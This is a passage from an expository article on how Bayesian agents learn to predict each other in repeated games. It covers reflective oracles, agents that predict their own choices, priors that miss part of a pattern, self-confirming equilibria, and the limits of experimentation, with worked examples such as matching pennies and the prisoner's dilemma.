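Matching pennies works the same way. Suppose A and B know each other's programs and play a single round. A asks the oracle whether B is more likely to show heads than tails, and shows heads if the answer is yes. B asks the same about A, and shows heads if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes to A, A would show heads and B would show tails, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong, since A would then show tails and B would show heads. The oracle can be consistent only if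 it answers each question yes or no with equal probability. Each agent then shows heads half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

Leike and colleagues extended this to agents who don't know each other's programs. Their set contains every program that can use random numbers and consult the oracle. Some of these programs run forever without answering, so the oracle's replies fill in the missing probability, and every program's probabilities for the next move then add up to one.

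A Bayesian's forecast is the average of all these programs' forecasts, weighted by the probability it assigns to each program. A program with access to the oracle can compute this average, because it can use the oracle to check whether the probability another program forecasts is above 50 per cent, then above 25 or 75, and so on, until the figure is as precise as necessary. So a program in the set also computes the Bayesian's forecast.

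The agent then has to choose the better move. Calculating the values of heads and tails ever more precisely would never show that they were exactly equal, so an agent that waited to be sure might wait forever. Instead it describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(heads) − V(tails) + 1) / 2,

where V is the expected value of a move on a scale from 0 to 1. It asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. If heads is better, the answer is yes. If tails is better, the answer is no. If they are equal, the answer may be random, but then either move is a best reply. The agent's whole strategy is therefore a program in the set. Two Bayesians who each give every program in the set some probability must give some to each other's actual strategies.

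In 2016, Leike and colleagues said that convergence in repeated games follows from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem if every agent knows the game and knows that the others are Bayesians. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the 2016 paper didn't prove this, and that the agents needn't know the others are Bayesians. They prove convergence for any computable repeated game whose rules the agents know. In matching pennies, agents who care little about the future end up showing heads about half the time, although they aren't instructed to randomise.

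The set avoids Nachbar's theorem because it fails his last condition, as it contains randomized strategies that have no deterministic counterpart in the set. The set avoids Foster and Young's theorem because its games have computable payoffs, and the oracle's answers can make two moves worth exactly the same. A bonus drawn from a continuous range is almost never a computable number, so both theorems can be true.

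A computer can approximate a reflective oracle but can't run one. Leike and colleagues describe a search that fills in answers to the first few questions, runs the programs concerned for a limited time, and checks for contradictions. It then moves on to more questions, longer runs and greater precision, backtracking whenever it gets stuck. The answers eventually settle, but nobody can tell how close they are at any given moment. An oracle that can be approximated this way is called limit-computable. It is less powerful than an oracle that determines whether any given program will ever stop, because that information can't be recovered from its random answers.

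Although the agents don't need a common prior, they do have to use the same oracle, which they couldn't have learned from watching each other. Many reflective oracles exist, and if two agents consulted different ones, each might be unable to represent the other's strategy. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify in general, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture.

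### Agents that predict themselves

The agents discussed so far treat their own choices as separate from the world they predict. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that make a single forecast of both what they will see and what they will do. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose. Two AI systems might be similar because they are copies of the same model or because they separately arrived at the same solution.

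Suppose two copies of an agent play one round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, and each thinks that whichever choice it makes, the other will make the same one with probability r. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3r dollars, and defecting has one of r + 5(1 − r). Cooperating is better if r is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. An agent that thinks its choice is no evidence of the other's will always defect, since defecting pays $2 more if the other cooperates and $1 more if it doesn't. Philosophers disagree about which way of reasoning is rational. Meulemans and colleagues adopt evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence of the other's.

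They prove that if these agents have a grain of truth, give every history some probability and plan further ahead as time passes, the agents approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent then does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs and accurately predicts what will happen. But it may still be wrong about what would follow from moves it never makes. If both copies always cooperate, for example, neither finds out whether the other would have defected along with it.

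Meulemans and colleagues extend the reflective-oracle method to show that a grain of truth is possible for such agents. They also introduce an alternative for this purpose, the reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor that averages over programs that can query the predictor itself. They prove that one exists for every suitable prior, but it imposes restrictions that a reflective oracle doesn't.

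| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent can ask about | Any program's output | The predictor's own forecasts |
| Programs that never answer | The oracle fills in the missing probability arbitrarily | They add nothing to the forecast |
| Agents' priors | May differ | Must be the same |
| Questions per move | Unlimited | Limited |
| How far ahead an agent can plan | Without limit | A limited number of steps |

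The inductor's forecasts resemble Solomonoff's more closely because it ignores programs that never output an answer, but it requires the agents to share a prior from the start. Even a shared prior may not determine the predictor, because Meulemans and colleagues don't know whether each prior has only one.

### When a prior misses part of the pattern

An agent without a grain of truth may be unable to predict even the regular parts of another's behaviour. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy explained why in an interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Suppose the even bits of a sequence follow a rule, and an agent has the right hypothesis about them but no correct hypothesis about the odd bits. Its beliefs about the even bits can still go wrong, because Bayes' rule weights each hypothesis by how well it predicts the whole sequence.

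Suppose B watches what A drinks each morning and how A gets home each evening. A's choices are independent from day to day, and B considers only two hypotheses, equally likely at first.

| | A drinks tea | A walks home |
|---|---|---|
| What A really does | 90% of days | 70% of days |
| B's first hypothesis | 50% | 70% |
| B's second hypothesis | 80% | 50% |

The first hypothesis is exactly right about the evenings. But if A drinks tea on 27 of the first 30 days and walks home on 21, B's odds favour the second hypothesis by about 1,760 to 1, because the first is so wrong about the mornings that their evidence outweighs that of the evenings. B ends up predicting A's walks no better than a coin toss would, and more days of watching only make B more confident in the second hypothesis.

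B could fix this by adding a hypothesis that combines 80 per cent for tea with 70 per cent for walking, which would soon predict better than the other two. A broad prior includes many such combinations, but it can still fail to learn some patterns. When no program generates the odd bits of a sequence, Solomonoff's predictor in its ordinary form can fail to learn that every even bit repeats the one before it. This happens because some programs may stop producing output, which makes the predictor's probabilities add up to less than one. A version that rescales the probabilities to add up to one learns every pattern of this kind that a program can describe.

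Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves that a predictor with a reflective oracle also learns the pattern in the even bits. The proof compares the predictor with a rival that follows the pattern on the even bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts on the odd bits. The oracle makes this rival one of the hypotheses the predictor already considers, so the predictor's total score can fall behind the rival's by at most a fixed amount. Their forecasts are the same on the odd bits, so any shortfall comes from the even bits. If specifying the rival takes 100 bits, the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability of 50 per cent or less at most 100 times. Similarly, an agent could learn how another responds to the weather without having a good theory of the weather.

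Kosoy prefers a different remedy, in which the agent uses a set of probability distributions and chooses the action with the best worst case. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent gets at least that worst-case payoff. Kosoy also said that agents who predict each other can't all be among each other's hypotheses. The trigger strategies and the reflective oracles are exceptions, but the trigger strategies cover very few ways of behaving, and the reflective oracles need a device that nobody can build.

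### What neither agent tests

Accurate forecasts of play cover only the moves the agents actually make. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where A defected in round 9, suppose B had in fact planned never to defect first.

| Round | What A would see if B had planned to defect from round 10 | What A sees, given that B planned never to defect first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | B cooperates | B cooperates |
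| 10 onwards | B defects | B defects, in retaliation |

Both plans lead to the same moves, so A remains 90 per cent sure that B would have defected in round 10 anyway, though B knows it wouldn't have. From then on they forecast each other perfectly, and both defect forever, earning $1 a round instead of $3. This is a Nash equilibrium, as Kalai and Lehrer's theorem leads us to expect. A could have learned the truth by cooperating in round 9, but given its beliefs, that wasn't worth the risk.

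Drew Fudenberg and David Levine named this kind of situation a self-confirming equilibrium in 1993. Each agent plays a best reply to its beliefs, and those beliefs are right about everything the agent sees but may be wrong about what would follow from a move that nobody makes.

With beliefs like these, two agents can keep acting in a way that they wouldn't under any shared belief. In a story adapted from one of Fudenberg and Levine's examples, two business partners will each earn $1 million if they stay together. If either goes to court, a judge will give the whole business, worth $3 million, to one of them, regardless of who brought the case. Each partner cares only about money and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the judge would favour the other. Each therefore expects an average of $600,000 from going to court, so both stay.

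Suppose instead that they agreed on the probability p that the judge would favour the first partner. The first would sue if p was above 1/3, and the second would sue if p was below 2/3. Every value of p meets at least one of these conditions, so at least one of them would sue. Anyone who knew the payoffs, including the partners, could therefore infer from the partnership's survival that the partners disagree. If they have different priors, this gives them no reason to change their minds. With a common prior, Aumann's averaging argument would rule out the disagreement once their reasons for staying were common knowledge.

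Agents who don't know the rules of their game can get stuck even more easily. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesians playing matching pennies without knowing it. A repeats heads, heads, tails, while B always shows heads, so A wins two rounds in three. Each is nearly certain at the start that any departure from its routine would reduce its payoff to zero forever. A could win every round by always showing heads, and B could do so by repeating tails, tails, heads. Neither tries, because each already wins some rounds and fears losing those winnings. Both priors contain a grain of truth, and both agents accurately forecast what they will see, but they never approach a Nash equilibrium.

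One remedy is to explore more than expected-utility maximisation recommends. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, then repeats the process. Leike and colleagues proved that agents who do this with a reflective oracle come to play nearly best replies in any computable game, even if they didn't know the rules at first. They still don't learn what would happen in situations that never arise. They also may not reach a good outcome. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that always defecting is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Which equilibrium the agents reach depends on their priors and on chance.

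The same problem arises when neither agent affects the other's payoffs. Suppose two agents repeatedly choose between a safe option that pays 50 cents and a risky one that pays either $1 or nothing. One thinks the risky option pays out 45 per cent of the time, and the other thinks 30 per cent. If both care only about the current round, both choose the safe option forever. They learn nothing from watching each other, since anyone who thought the figure was below 50 per cent would do the same. They never find out whose estimate was closer, and if the true figure is 80 per cent, each gives up 30 cents a round on average.

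Patience can help. Suppose both agents know that the risky option either always pays or never does, so that a single try would settle the matter. An agent that gives "always" a probability of p, and values each round's payoff at δ times the one before, gains by trying it if

p + (1 − p) × δ/2 > 1/2.

This requires δ to be above 0.18 at p = 0.45 and above 0.57 at p = 0.3. If δ is 0.4 for both agents, and neither counts on learning from the other, the more hopeful agent tries the risky option and the other doesn't. The second agent then learns the answer without trying the risky option itself, by seeing whether the first one sticks with it.

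When results depend partly on luck, even patient agents can stop experimenting before they find the best action. The economist Michael Rothschild proved this in 1974 for a shop that is unsure how many customers will buy at each of two prices. A shop that experiments as much as is worthwhile may still settle forever on the less profitable price after an unlucky run. Two identical shops can therefore end up charging different prices.

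Watching each other makes such mistakes less likely. Suppose the risky option pays out either 60 or 30 per cent of the time, and two short-sighted agents are both 75 per cent sure that it is 60. They expect 52.5 cents from it, so both try it. One failure lowers an agent's confidence to 63 per cent and its expected payoff to 49 cents, so an agent on its own would stop trying the option. If the true figure is 60 per cent, a lone agent has a 40 per cent chance of failing on its first try and stopping.

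In the next case, each agent sees the other's choices but not the other's results. If one agent fails on the first try and the other succeeds, the first plays safe in round 2, but it sees the second carry on and infers that the second succeeded. Its confidence rises to 77 per cent, and it goes back to the risky option in round 3. If both fail, each sees the other stop, and their confidence falls to 49 per cent. Both then expect about 45 cents from the risky option and never try it again. If the risky option's true chance of success is 60 per cent, both agents fail on the first try 16 per cent of the time.

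In 1998, Masaki Aoyagi studied two far-sighted players who see each other's choices but not the results. He showed that, under certain conditions on the possible payoffs, both eventually settle on the same option in any equilibrium. That option may be the worse one. If both settle on the safe option, neither gets any more evidence about the other option.
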